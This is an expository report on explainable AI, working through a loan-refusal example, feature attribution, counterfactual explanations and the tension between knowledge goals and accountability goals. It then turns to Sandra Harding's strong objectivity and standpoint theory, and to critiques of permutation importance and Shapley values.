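# Whether knowledge goals and accountability goals can be separated in explanations of machine learning models

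## What people want when they ask for an explanation of a model

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to past examples, rather than a set of rules that a programmer writes by hand. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, employers use them to rank job candidates, and doctors use them in diagnosis. Some models are so large that even the people who build them cannot follow how an input leads to an output. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to explain them. People who ask for these explanations often want both to know how the model works and to have somebody answer for what it does. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether these two aims can be separated, and in what sense.

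### One refusal, several questions

The usual example is a loan. A woman who earns £30,000 a year applies to a bank, the bank runs her details through a model, the score falls below the bank's cut-off, and the bank turns her down. The figure comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who imagined the lender adding that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan. When she asks why, she may be asking any of these:

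- How did the model compute the score?
- Which facts about her made a difference to it?
- Was the bank justified in refusing her?
- Who has to answer for the refusal?
- What could she change to get the loan next time?

An explanation that serves one purpose well can be useless for another. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the research, gives the example of Alice, who learns that a bank refused her mortgage because her credit score was too low. She knows why she was refused, but not what to do next.

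Even the question about computation has several parts. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) traces a job candidate's rejection through five stages: the training data, the learning process, the learned function, the choice of measurements used to represent the candidate, and the output in her case. A different choice at any stage might have changed the result. Kasirzadeh observes that most XAI methods deal only with the learned function or with the features behind a single output.

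Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, argues that someone whose credit card application fails wants to know both what caused the decision and what reasons would justify it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) draws on a finer philosophical distinction between explanatory, motivating and normative reasons. Roughly, the low score explains the refusal, the bank's wish to avoid bad debts motivated it, and it is a normative question whether an income of £30,000 really counts in favour of refusing.

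Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the question of justification more precise. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay must estimate each applicant's probability of repayment from her features. It lends when the estimate exceeds a threshold that reflects how much risk it accepts. Refusing an applicant can be wrong because she would in fact have repaid, or because an accurate estimate based on her true features would have exceeded the threshold. The second error can occur because the model is poor or because the bank has the wrong income on file. They call the attempt to correct either error contestation, and distinguish it from recourse, where the applicant accepts the decision as correct and asks what she can change. They set aside the complaint that the bank's threshold or aims are themselves unfair.

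### What a trained model is, and why it can be opaque

To train a credit model, a bank collects records of past borrowers. Each record lists features such as income and missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm starts with more or less arbitrary numbers, called weights, and uses them to predict repayment for every record. It measures the total error with a formula called a loss function, shifts the weights slightly to lower the error, and repeats the process many times. The trained model is the function that predicts repayment using the final weights.

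Sometimes anyone can read the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is

score = 410 + 4 × (income in thousands of pounds) + 10 × (years of credit history) − 30 × (missed payments)

and that the bank lends at 600 or above. The applicant has an income of £30,000, four years of credit history and one missed payment. Her score is 410 + 120 + 40 − 30 = 540.

A neural network does the same job with layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Its internal state can include millions of interdependent variables, and Wachter and colleagues point out that this makes the state extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a form she could reason with. A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Opacity is relative to a person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Müller quotes, calls a process opaque to someone at a given time if that person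 does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements.

Müller distinguishes three degrees of opacity. Under "shallow" opacity, the bank knows how the system reached its output, or could find out, but does not tell the applicant. Under standard or "black box" opacity, the bank's own analysts do not know either, and under "deep" opacity they could not possibly find out. Disclosure removes only the shallow kind. Training can also be opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "learning opacity" for our failure to understand the dynamics of the learning process, as distinct from the function it produces.

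### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, like the points formula above. It needs no separate explanation of how it produced the score, although it may still need to be justified.

Feature attribution, also called feature importance, gives each input a number for its share in the output, relative to a comparison case called the baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant, with an income of £40,000, six years of credit history, half a missed payment and a score of 615, then the refused applicant's income contributes 4 × (30 − 40) = −40 points, her credit history −20 and her missed payment −15. These add up to −75, the difference between the baseline score and her score of 540. SHAP, a popular attribution method, assigns the same values for a simple additive formula like this one. The shares are much harder to interpret for models in which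 features interact.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Our applicant is 60 points short. Each £1,000 of income adds 4 points, so an income of £45,000 would have been enough, as would six more years of credit history. Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest sufficient change ideal but accept that a larger one may help more, depending, for instance, on which facts the person can change. The advice holds only while the bank keeps the same model.

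Counterfactuals and attributions give different information about the same formula. If an applicant saw income ranked first in the attributions and raised hers to the average of £40,000, she would score 580 and the bank would refuse her again. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a rejected applicant receives a list of the top 100 features when $200 more income would have secured the loan.

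Finally, a language model can write an explanation of its own output. The explanation is easy to read but is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the output. This is the problem of faithfulness, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input.

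Organisations also use language models to explain decisions made by another system, and even a true explanation can omit what a person needs to know to reverse the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing fails under two independent rules, one about assets and one about owning a home. The language model's explanation mentions only the assets, so a family that acted on it would be refused again. Across 20 language models, when a denial had several reasons and the explanation gave one true reason in full, 37% of the time the person could not reverse the decision by changing only what the explanation cited.

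### Knowing how it works and having someone answer for it

An epistemic goal is the aim of knowing or understanding something, here how a model works or why it gave an output. A social goal concerns how people treat one another, such as accountability, fairness or the ability to contest a decision. The applicant has epistemic goals when she asks about the computation and which facts mattered, and a social goal when she asks who answers for the refusal. Asking whether the refusal was justified involves both kinds of goal, because the answer depends on facts about the decision and norms for judging them.

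In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) argue that knowledge goals and accountability goals are intertwined in this field. They write that the demand for an explanation is not only a demand for knowledge of the algorithm but often "also part of an ethical demand for greater accountability or transparency". They make this point alongside the philosopher Sandra Harding's remark that the explanations modern science prefers have not served every project best.

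Their phrase joins accountability and transparency with an "or", but the two differ. Transparency means that information about a model or its use is available. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government that writers on AI have since drawn on, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this view, an actor who cannot face consequences is only providing information. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include forums such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get results.

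In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) break accountability into questions that apply to any case: who is accountable, to whom, about what, in which context, by what standard, through what process and with what result. In the loan example, the bank might answer to an ombudsman for refusing the application, under lending law, through a complaints procedure that can lead to a new decision. The model is not one of the parties. Müller suggests that people are currently looking for a way for the humans who use such a system to explain the decisions they based on it.

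Suppose the bank publishes its points formula on its website. This provides a high degree of transparency, but no accountability if nobody with the standing to question the bank ever does so. Bovens makes the same point about open government, which he considers a very important prerequisite for accountability but "not enough" to constitute it.

### Three senses of "separate"

Whether the epistemic and social goals can be separated depends on what "separate" means. The literature has no settled terms for this, so this report uses its own division into three senses. The goals are *separate in meaning* if one can state each without mentioning the other. They are *separate in standard* if one can judge how well an explanation meets the epistemic goal without referring to any social purpose. They are *separate in practice* if someone can achieve one goal without achieving the other.

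The applicant can say that she wants to know how her details became a score of 540. She can also say that she wants the bank to answer to the ombudsman for refusing her. Neither statement mentions the other wish, which is a fair case for separation in meaning. (Bovens's definition does contain a duty to explain, but what the actor has to explain is its own conduct, and that need not extend to the workings of a model.)

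It does not follow that the two goals have separate standards. If the baseline for the attributions changes from the average applicant to the average successful one, with an income of £50,000, six years of credit history and no missed payments, her income contributes −80, her credit history −20 and her missed payment −30. A letter from the bank giving the two main reasons would now list her missed payment second, instead of her short credit history. Both calculations are right about the formula, so deciding which is the better explanation may require saying what the letter is for, and that could well be a social purpose. Shanklin and colleagues argue something close to this about the notices that US lenders must send after refusing credit. They say that measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and that choosing among the measures depends partly on institutional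 and normative considerations. A counterfactual seems easier to judge without reference to a purpose, at least on whether it is true, because anyone can enter £45,000 into the formula and see whether the score reaches 600.

In practice, the two goals can separate in either direction. One is knowledge without accountability. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant who receives the reasons for her refusal but cannot check the data or test whether a change would alter the outcome. She understands the decision but cannot challenge it. The bank could leave her in that position whichever baseline it used, so this kind of separation provides no evidence about standards.

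Accountability without knowledge is harder to achieve. If an applicant accuses a bank of marking down her neighbourhood, an ombudsman who cannot find out whether the model does this has no basis for a ruling. The obvious test is to run her application again with a different postcode, and the result does not depend on anyone's purposes. Wanting to know what the model does and wanting to hold the bank accountable are still different goals, but in this dispute the second depends on the first.

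Knowledge and accountability goals can be separate in practice even if one is defined in terms of the other. For example, a legislature could define accountability for credit scoring to include a duty to make applicants understand the model. The definition of accountability would then depend on understanding, but a bank could still teach applicants the whole formula and face no consequences for misusing it.

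The main positions differ over these senses. Hancox-Li and Kumar hold that the goals are entangled because explanation methods already contain value choices. A related view is that social stakes determine how much anyone must understand before an explanation is good enough. Others hold that the goals are distinct and need different tools. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), for example, favours justifying a credit decision to the applicant over giving her formulae and weights that she cannot use. An intermediate view is that accountability depends on knowledge but is a different goal. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) attributes this view to defenders of Bovens's definition, who consider transparency and explainability necessary for accountability but not enough to constitute it.

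## Harding's claim that favoured scientific explanations do not serve every project

In *Strong objectivity*, a 1995 paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Sandra Harding wrote that the kinds of explanation modern science favours "have not always been the most effective ones for all projects". Her examples were achieving environmental balance and preventing chronic bodily malfunctions. Her claim is modest, since she did not call the favoured explanations false and would be right if another kind of explanation served even one project better.

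Harding's remark is part of a paper with a broader aim. She wanted philosophers to ask how to update the notion of objectivity to make it useful for present-day research, rather than whether someone sides with objectivity or with relativism. Her answer, "strong objectivity", drops the requirement that research be neutral between social values. She considered neutrality an obstacle to objectivity wherever distorting interests had shaped a research project from the start. How much the remark supports depends largely on whether one reads it alone or as part of this programme.

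### One disease and two projects

High blood pressure is a chronic malfunction with a well-understood mechanism. When pressure in the kidney drops, the kidney releases an enzyme called renin, which cuts a protein in the blood to make angiotensin I. Another enzyme, ACE, converts this into angiotensin II, which narrows the arteries and makes the kidneys hold on to salt and water. Both effects raise blood pressure, and drugs that interrupt this sequence lower it in many patients.

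This explanation is close to ideal for a drug designer. She can use it to choose a molecule to block, predict what blocking it will do, and anticipate some side effects, since ACE also acts on other molecules. This kind of knowledge helped chemists develop ACE inhibitors, now among the most common blood pressure drugs.

An official who wants fewer people to develop high blood pressure asks other questions, such as why the condition is more common in one country than in another, or more common now than forty years ago. She also asks where the salt in people's diet comes from, who decides how much goes into bread and ready meals, and what fresh food costs in the districts with the most cases. The renin pathway is relevant to her, because the way the kidneys handle salt is part of the reason that eating less of it helps. But a description of the pathway doesn't cover any of these questions,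 and it leaves out most of what she could change, which is outside the body.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a town has 10,000 adults. Doctors have diagnosed high blood pressure in 1,000 of them, who each have a 10% chance of a stroke in the next ten years. The other 9,000 each have a 2% chance. The town can expect 100 strokes among the patients and 180 among everybody else. A drug that cuts the patients' risk by a third would prevent about 33 strokes. If food manufacturers used less salt and everyone's risk fell by 15%, that would prevent 42. With other figures the drug would prevent more strokes, but nobody could make the comparison from the pathway alone.

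The official may not find the cause by comparing patients with their healthy neighbours, because they all eat the same bread. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers who compared individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. They would need to compare that population with one that smoked less to see the effect of smoking.

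Harding's own medical examples are similar. In *Stronger Objectivity for Sciences From Below* (2019, reprinted from a 2015 book), Harding criticises doctors for treating depression in women with drugs such as Valium without addressing its causes. She makes the empirical claim, in passing, that these causes are mostly oppressive social relations. Her COVID-19 example needs less argument. In *The myth of pure science*, a short essay for general readers, she points out that the virus can infect anyone, but poor people's living conditions make them more likely to catch it and leave them with fewer resources to deal with it. A complete account of how the virus enters a cell would not explain that difference.

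### Three readings of the remark

Harding's sentence can carry claims of quite different strength:

- **Usefulness:** how much an explanation helps depends on what someone is trying to do.
- **Selection:** the kinds of explanation that scientists look for reflect somebody's values.
- **Standards:** what makes an explanation good, as an explanation, includes social values.

The sentence supports the usefulness reading on its own, and the blood pressure case is enough to establish it. A firm believer in value-free science can also accept this claim. A health official cannot do much with the account of the renin pathway, but that makes it no less true and no worse at explaining how ACE inhibitors work. On this reading, the epistemic and social goals can still have separate standards. They can also be separate in practice, since physiologists could understand the pathway completely while the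 number of patients kept rising.

The word "favored" gives some support to the selection reading, since it implies that somebody did the favouring. But the reading also requires that scientists had another kind of explanation available and passed it over because of what they or their funders valued. They may have had other reasons. Researchers can isolate an enzyme in a laboratory far more easily than the price of vegetables, so they may prefer molecular explanations partly because these are easier to test. Only the history of a particular field can settle which reason mattered more.

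Even where the selection reading is true, there is a natural way to separate the role of evidence from that of values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that evidence helps inquirers to track truths, while social values help them to use those truths to build representations that serve their practical aims. On this view, a health ministry's values could give it a reason to study salt in bread, but no reason to believe that salt raises blood pressure.

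The standards reading requires an argument that being effective for a project is part of what makes an explanation good. One could argue that every explanation answers a question, and that the question determines which causes are relevant. This is plausible, but it does not bring in social values, because researchers can answer a question such as "Why does this country have more cases than that one?" well or badly whatever they think about public health. The standards reading also requires the claim that what people ought to care about helps to determine which question an explanation has to answer.

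Neither of Harding's examples, protecting an environment and preventing a disease, involves asking an official or a company to justify itself. Both are practical projects that call for knowledge of causes, though perhaps of different causes from those a laboratory studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that "explaining" a decision in ordinary English can mean justifying it, whereas theorists of scientific explanation have restricted themselves to a narrower range of cases. The favoured explanations may well serve accountability badly too, but that claim needs its own argument.

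### Values that researchers share

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, supplies several of the missing premises. Feminist researchers in biology and the social sciences had found male-centred bias in a great deal of respected work, and she asks how people with an openly political motive had produced less distorted results than people who were trying to be neutral. Harding thinks the earlier researchers' carelessness in applying the existing methods is only part of the answer, because the methods themselves cannot detect a certain kind of bias.

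Harding argues that when scientists with different values repeat one another's work, and those values have affected their results, the results will differ and someone will look for the cause. If all the scientists hold the same values, their results will agree and nobody will look. Scientific method is therefore fairly good at removing the values on which researchers differ, but it has no procedure even for identifying the values they share. A comparison reveals only what varies between the things compared, which is also why the salt in the bread went unnoticed.

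According to Harding, most anthropological accounts of non-Western societies relied on male anthropologists who interviewed and observed only men. They described "man the hunter" as the provider, although hunter-gatherers mainly ate seeds, roots, berries and small animals that women collected or caught, and had meat from the hunt only occasionally. Another man who repeated the same interviews would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

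Harding also thinks that scientists apply their methods too late. Philosophers of science traditionally distinguished the context of discovery, in which researchers choose problems and form hypotheses, from the context of justification, in which they test them. Harding objects that rules governing only the testing cannot address the values built into the choice of problem and the concepts used to state it. This objection is the part of her argument that bears most directly on the remark about favoured explanations. If everyone in a field assumes that explaining a disease means finding a molecular pathway, they can rigorously test every proposed pathway without ever asking about the bread.

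Harding's remedy comes from standpoint theory, which holds that people's position in society affects what they can easily come to know, and that for some subjects a subordinate group's position is a better place to begin. The idea goes back to Hegel on master and slave and Marx on the industrial working class. Harding recommends that researchers "start thought from marginalized lives". She takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who observed that women did most of the work of caring for bodies and houses. This left men in ruling groups free for abstract work, and they came to see the care as natural behaviour rather than labour. Someone who starts from these women's lives will ask why the work falls to them and what follows for the economy and the state.

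These lives supply the questions, but the answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in policymakers' decisions. Researchers need not belong to the group they start from, and Harding repeatedly reminds her readers that Hegel was not a slave. She also says that starting from these lives is necessary but not sufficient for maximising objectivity.

Harding shares much of this picture with Donna Haraway, a historian of science who introduced the term "situated knowledges" in a 1988 essay. The essay, which began as a commentary on one of Harding's books, criticised what Haraway called the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular. Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from somebody in some place at some time, but she still held that some views are better than others. In a passage that Harding quotes, she asks for both an account of how all knowledge claims depend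 on history and "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts" of a real world. Haraway also thought that people could learn to see from positions other than their own, and that they were responsible for the positions they chose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* discusses faithfulness to facts separately from the absence of normative commitments, and Harding's proposal amounts to keeping the first and giving up the second. Harding argues that the neutral ideal is too narrow in practice, because it catches only the values on which qualified researchers differ. It is also too broad, because it would remove every social value, including ones that have improved research. She claims that values which advance democracy have "systematically generated less partial and distorted beliefs than others". The core of objectivity that she keeps is fairness to the evidence,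 to one's critics, and to the most severe criticisms one can imagine.

Harding considers the proposal to keep neutrality as the goal and treat starting from marginalised lives as a better way to reach it. Harding replies that the results would still be the thought of a particular era, with assumptions that later generations will notice, and that the proposal would make beliefs we judge true appear to have no social causes. This shows that researchers will never be fully neutral, but that is no more a reason to stop trying than the impossibility of a perfectly exact measurement is a reason to stop reducing error.

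Harding's position on the standards reading is unclear. She usually describes better beliefs as less partial, less distorted or less false, which are epistemic terms, and treats social values as a means of reaching such beliefs. But she also says that research should be fair to "the highest ethical principles and the goals of social justice", which makes a social value one of the standards. A reader who rejects that standard can still accept the argument about shared values.

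### Lacey on research strategies in agriculture

The philosopher Hugh Lacey defends something close to the selection reading but rejects the standards reading. In *Is Science Value Free?* (1999) and in later work on genetically modified crops, he argues that scientists must adopt a strategy before they can investigate anything. The strategy determines what kinds of theory they consider and what kinds of data they collect.

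Most modern science follows what Lacey calls materialist strategies. Researchers describe things in terms of their underlying structures, processes and laws, and leave out their place in human life. A crop scientist using these strategies studies a seed as an organism with a genome, and the research may lead to a variety that resists an insect or tolerates a weedkiller. Agroecologists follow a different strategy and study the whole farm, including its yield, the soil, the other species in the field, the farmers' own knowledge, and whether the community can keep control of its seed and make a living.

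Lacey thinks that materialist strategies dominate partly because controlling nature is highly valued, and that people who care more about sustainable and locally controlled farming have reason to support agroecology. Once research is under way, however, he wants scientists to accept a theory only because it fits the evidence and meets similar cognitive criteria, without regard to moral or political values. On his view, disliking genetically modified maize is no reason to deny that the inserted gene kills the insect.

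His argument makes Harding's example of environmental balance more concrete and shows how the choice of a strategy can affect a factual dispute. Supporters of genetically modified crops have claimed that farmers have no alternative capable of feeding the world. Molecular biology cannot test this empirical claim, because testing it requires studying the alternatives in the field. If nearly all the money goes to one strategy, the claim may look well supported only because few people have been in a position to refute it.

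Harding would resist Lacey's distinction between choosing a strategy and accepting a theory. She holds that beliefs shared across a culture function as evidence at every stage of research, including the interpretation of data and the decision to stop collecting it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Harding's claim is about how researchers reach their conclusions, while Lacey's is about what should count in favour of a conclusion. A shared prejudice could affect how researchers interpret all their data without being a reason to believe the result.

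### Whether a social motive makes research less reliable

*Objectivity for sciences from below* (Harding, 2015) answers the common objection that feminist research is political and therefore untrustworthy. Harding argues that this objection confuses the motive for research with its reliability. Military interests do not make weapons worse at killing, and concern about health does not in itself damage medical research. In *After Mr. Nowhere* (2015), she adds that a drug maker's hope of getting rich does not stop the drug from working. She asks why research for social justice should be any different if research for armies and companies can count as objective. She accepts that some social values make research less reliable, and that not all research with a social justice motive is good.

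The argument helps those who want to separate epistemic from social goals, perhaps more than Harding intended. An engineer can find out how accurate a rifle is by firing it at a target and counting the hits, without asking who designed it or why. So at least one standard of success makes no reference to the maker's values. Harding needs such a standard herself. She says that some values improve research and others damage it, but nobody could tell which are which if their way of judging research already favoured certain values.

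Harding's examples are of limited help because they separate the judgement of research from people's motives for doing it, but not from every purpose. An engineer has to know what a rifle is for before she can choose a test of its reliability. Similarly, a trial of a blood pressure drug might measure the patients' blood pressure, the number of strokes they have, or the number of strokes in the whole town, and the drug could do well on one measure and poorly on another. People's motives don't affect the result on any of these measures, but the choice of measure may depend on what they want the drug to achieve. The examples also leave open how much evidence is enough when a mistake would have serious consequences.

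Her drug example is also less clear-cut than the rifle example. Companies have sometimes left unfavourable trials unpublished, so a commercial motive can distort what doctors know about a drug even when each published trial is accurate. This fits her view that only some motives do harm in some circumstances, and it suggests that one has to look at how the research was done to tell whether a motive did harm.

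### Objections to standpoint theory

The usefulness reading would still hold if standpoint theory were entirely wrong, and Lacey reaches the selection reading by a different argument. Standpoint theory matters most for stronger conclusions drawn from Harding's work, and critics have attacked it on several grounds.

One charge against Harding is relativism, since if all knowledge comes from some social position, perhaps each position has its own truth. Harding accepts the sociological fact that different groups believe different things, but she rejects the claim that their beliefs are equally valid as fatal to any scientific project, including feminist ones. The claim that only man the hunter made important contributions to human history conflicts with its denial, just as a flat earth conflicts with a round one. In the later chapter, Harding is willing to accept the label "principled relativism",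 but uses it to mean that people will go on holding conflicting beliefs, each with evidence that seems impeccable to those who hold it. This answers the charge as usually stated, but offers less guidance when two groups have examined each other's evidence and still disagree.

A harder problem is how to rank standpoints without a neutral standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Helen Longino argued that standpoint theory has no non-circular way to decide which positions are privileged. To choose the lives from which research should start, researchers must already know who is marginalised and how this affects what people can see. That knowledge is itself social theory, produced from some standpoint. In a note to her chapter, Harding concedes that scientists who pick the most favourable position do not stand outside history when they do so, and says this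 is why they must also study themselves.

Other defenders have weakened the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Wylie finds a consensus among feminist epistemologists that no standpoint has automatic privilege. The weaker claim is that "insider-outsiders", members of subordinate groups who need accurate knowledge of powerful people's world to get by in it, sometimes have an advantage with particular problems. For example, a domestic worker may know things about her employer's household that the employer does not know about hers. Harding gave up the phrase "epistemic privilege" because readers took it to mean that oppressed people's reports could not be mistaken.

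This retreat removes much of the circularity, because researchers don't need a theory of oppression to weigh the food that arrives in a camp and see who brought it. But they can then recognise an advantage only case by case, after the work is done, whereas Harding had hoped for a method of deciding in advance where to start.

Kimberlé Crenshaw raised a related difficulty about who shares a standpoint. Inequalities of race, sex and class combine in complicated ways, so women do not all experience the same oppression or share a single position from which to understand it. Harding had already accepted this variety, saying that there is no typical woman's life and that research should start from many lives, some of them in conflict. This makes "start from marginalised lives" a less definite instruction, since two such lives may suggest incompatible questions.

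Finally, the evidence that a marginalised standpoint improves research is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to make the claim precise enough to test. Miriam Solomon suggests that achieving a feminist standpoint involves traits that psychologists associate with creative thinking, and Laura Ruetsche suggests that it may involve a trained ability to recognise certain kinds of evidence, such as social interactions among primates. Kristina Rolin and Wylie point to research on why there are so few women in science, where they judge that feminist researchers have produced theories that fit the evidence better than their colleagues' theories do. These cases make it credible that the advantage sometimes exists. But sympathetic philosophers selected them as successes, and without a count of the failures we cannot tell how often the advantage occurs. Nor can we tell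 whether it comes from the standpoint itself, since any group of newcomers might notice what an established field had overlooked.

Hancox-Li and Kumar use Harding's remark to illustrate how epistemic goals intersect with social ones. They introduce accountability only through their own premise that an ethical demand lies behind many requests for an explanation.

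## The view that explanation methods already contain value choices

Besides drawing on Harding, Hancox-Li and Kumar argue from the history and mathematics of feature importance. They argue that anyone who designs a measure of importance has to choose what counts as important, and that these choices go unnoticed because they look purely technical. They call the preferences behind these choices epistemic values, such as a preference for accurate predictions or for a method that works the same way everywhere. If they are right, an engineer who picks a standard method also takes on its designers' preferences.

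### Importance as lost accuracy

Their history begins with *Statistical Modeling* (2001), in which the statistician Leo Breiman divided his profession into two cultures. Most statisticians assumed that a fairly simple formula plus random noise had produced their data, and drew conclusions from the formula's coefficients. A minority, which he put at 2%, treated the process behind the data as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted new cases well. Breiman had spent thirteen years consulting on problems such as forecasting ozone levels in Los Angeles and identifying ships by radar, and he sided with the minority.

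One of his algorithms, the random forest, consists of many decision trees that each vote on a case. Nobody can follow all the trees at once, so Breiman needed another way to find out which variables mattered. He suggested calling a variable important if deleting it seriously reduces the accuracy of the predictions. But his procedure does not delete anything. It shuffles one variable's values among the cases, so that each patient gets some other patient's blood test result, and counts how many more mistakes the forest makes. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write the importance of feature j as

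VI(j) = Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

where f(xᵢ) is the prediction for case i, yᵢ is the true result, L measures the error, and the sum runs over all the cases. Suppose a credit model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If it makes 180 after the bank shuffles the applicants' incomes and 110 after it shuffles the lengths of their credit histories, income has an importance of 80 and credit history an importance of 10.

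To delete features properly, the bank would have to train a new model for each feature it left out. Shuffling needs only the model the bank already has. Hooker and Mentch list other advantages: shuffling works with any kind of model, has no settings to adjust, gives statistically stable results, and is easy to explain to people in applied fields. Hancox-Li and Kumar add a historical reason. Statisticians had usually measured importance so they could drop the unimportant variables and get a smaller model, closer to the real process. Breiman liked forests because they could keep every variable, so he had no reason to do more than simulate a removal.

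Measuring a feature's importance by shuffling its values can mislead when features are related. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions about them. Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data for which they knew the true formula. Two closely correlated features had the same coefficient as three unrelated ones, so all five should have ranked equally. Permutation measures ranked them correctly for linear models, but for random forests and neural networks they ranked the correlated pair higher, often above a feature with a larger coefficient. These more flexible models predicted poorly for combinations of values that rarely occurred in the data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), which proposes ways of restricting the shuffle, still describes permutation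 measures as widely adopted, and gives retired children as another example of the data they create.

Ease of computation and ease of explanation are practical values, so this is fair evidence that such values influenced which measure people used. It is also evidence that researchers can show that a measure is misleading without mentioning anyone's values.

Breiman's own medical example used records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables each, and shuffling singled out variables 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better, because the two were highly correlated and each could stand in for the other. Deleting either one would do little harm, so both are unimportant by the deletion test but important by the shuffling test. Breiman knew this and counted it in favour of shuffling, but he conceded that importance did not yet have a satisfactory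 theoretical definition. *Remembering Leo Breiman* distinguishes a predictor that is accurate by itself from one whose absence harms the performance of the others. Variable 12 is important in the first sense and hardly at all in the second, and more data on hepatitis could not settle which sense is right.

Hancox-Li and Kumar are less convincing about Breiman's motives. They present him as an instrumentalist who valued useful predictions over truth, and they connect this with his work for government and defence clients. As evidence, they quote him saying that the goal is "accurate information" and that interpretability is a secondary goal "that can be finessed". But they joined two sentences from twenty pages apart, and the second is about stock prediction and credit rating. Breiman's main argument was that a model which predicts better also gives more reliable information about the process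 behind the data. In any case, Harding's point about weapons and drugs applies here too, because military money would not make a method inaccurate.

They also say that two commentators, Brad Efron and Bruce Hoadley, argued against Breiman's conception of importance and pointed to an approach the field did not take. This slightly overstates the two men's objections. Efron asked in what sense the hepatitis variables were important. Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, said he liked the idea but doubted that anyone could really measure importance, because for any accurate model that relies on a variable, there is an equally accurate one that doesn't use it. His company also preferred models in which no variable dominated, because a relationship that holds this year may not hold next year.

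*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) supports the wider claim that accuracy is itself a value-laden test. In 2012 a neural network did strikingly well in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Dotan and Milli argue that researchers then switched to neural networks and also began to compare models mainly under the conditions that suit neural networks, with a great deal of data and computing power. Those conditions favour organisations that own both and count against privacy and the environment, whether or not anyone intended this. A field that judges its models by accuracy can easily come to define importance by accuracy too.

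### Dividing a score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which takes its mathematics from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a team's earnings when the amount depends on who takes part. His solution was to let the members join one at a time, credit each with the increase that follows, and average the credits over every possible order of joining. In SHAP the features are the members and the model's output is the earnings. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

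φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Hancox-Li and Kumar concentrate on one property of these values, which is that the shares add up to the whole. They call it additivity and give two versions. *Completeness* requires that

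f(x) = f(x′) + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

where x is the person's data and x′ is a baseline. *Local accuracy* requires that

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁h₁(x) + … + φₙhₙ(x)

where φ₀ is a baseline output and hᵢ(x) is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The two are the same if φ₀ equals f(x′) and every feature is present. The refused applicant's attributions met the requirement, since they added up to the gap between her score and the average applicant's.

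Additivity is natural for a points formula, which works by adding, but less natural where features interact. Suppose a model gives 10 points to applicants who have both a steady job and a clean record and 0 to everyone else, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. For someone who has both, the Shapley values are 5 for the job and 5 for the record, which add up to 10. But she would lose all 10 points if she lost either one, so scoring each feature by how much she would lose without it gives 10 for the job and 10 for the record. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but additivity rules out the second because it adds up to 20 rather than 10.

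Statisticians have made the same complaint. Verdinelli and Wasserman, in *Feature Importance* (2023), see no clear reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact. Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), point out that when a model multiplies its inputs, Shapley values can give every feature the same share of the output, whatever the feature's value. For instance, if three independent features each average zero and a person's values are 1, 2 and 5, the output is 10 and each feature gets a third of it.

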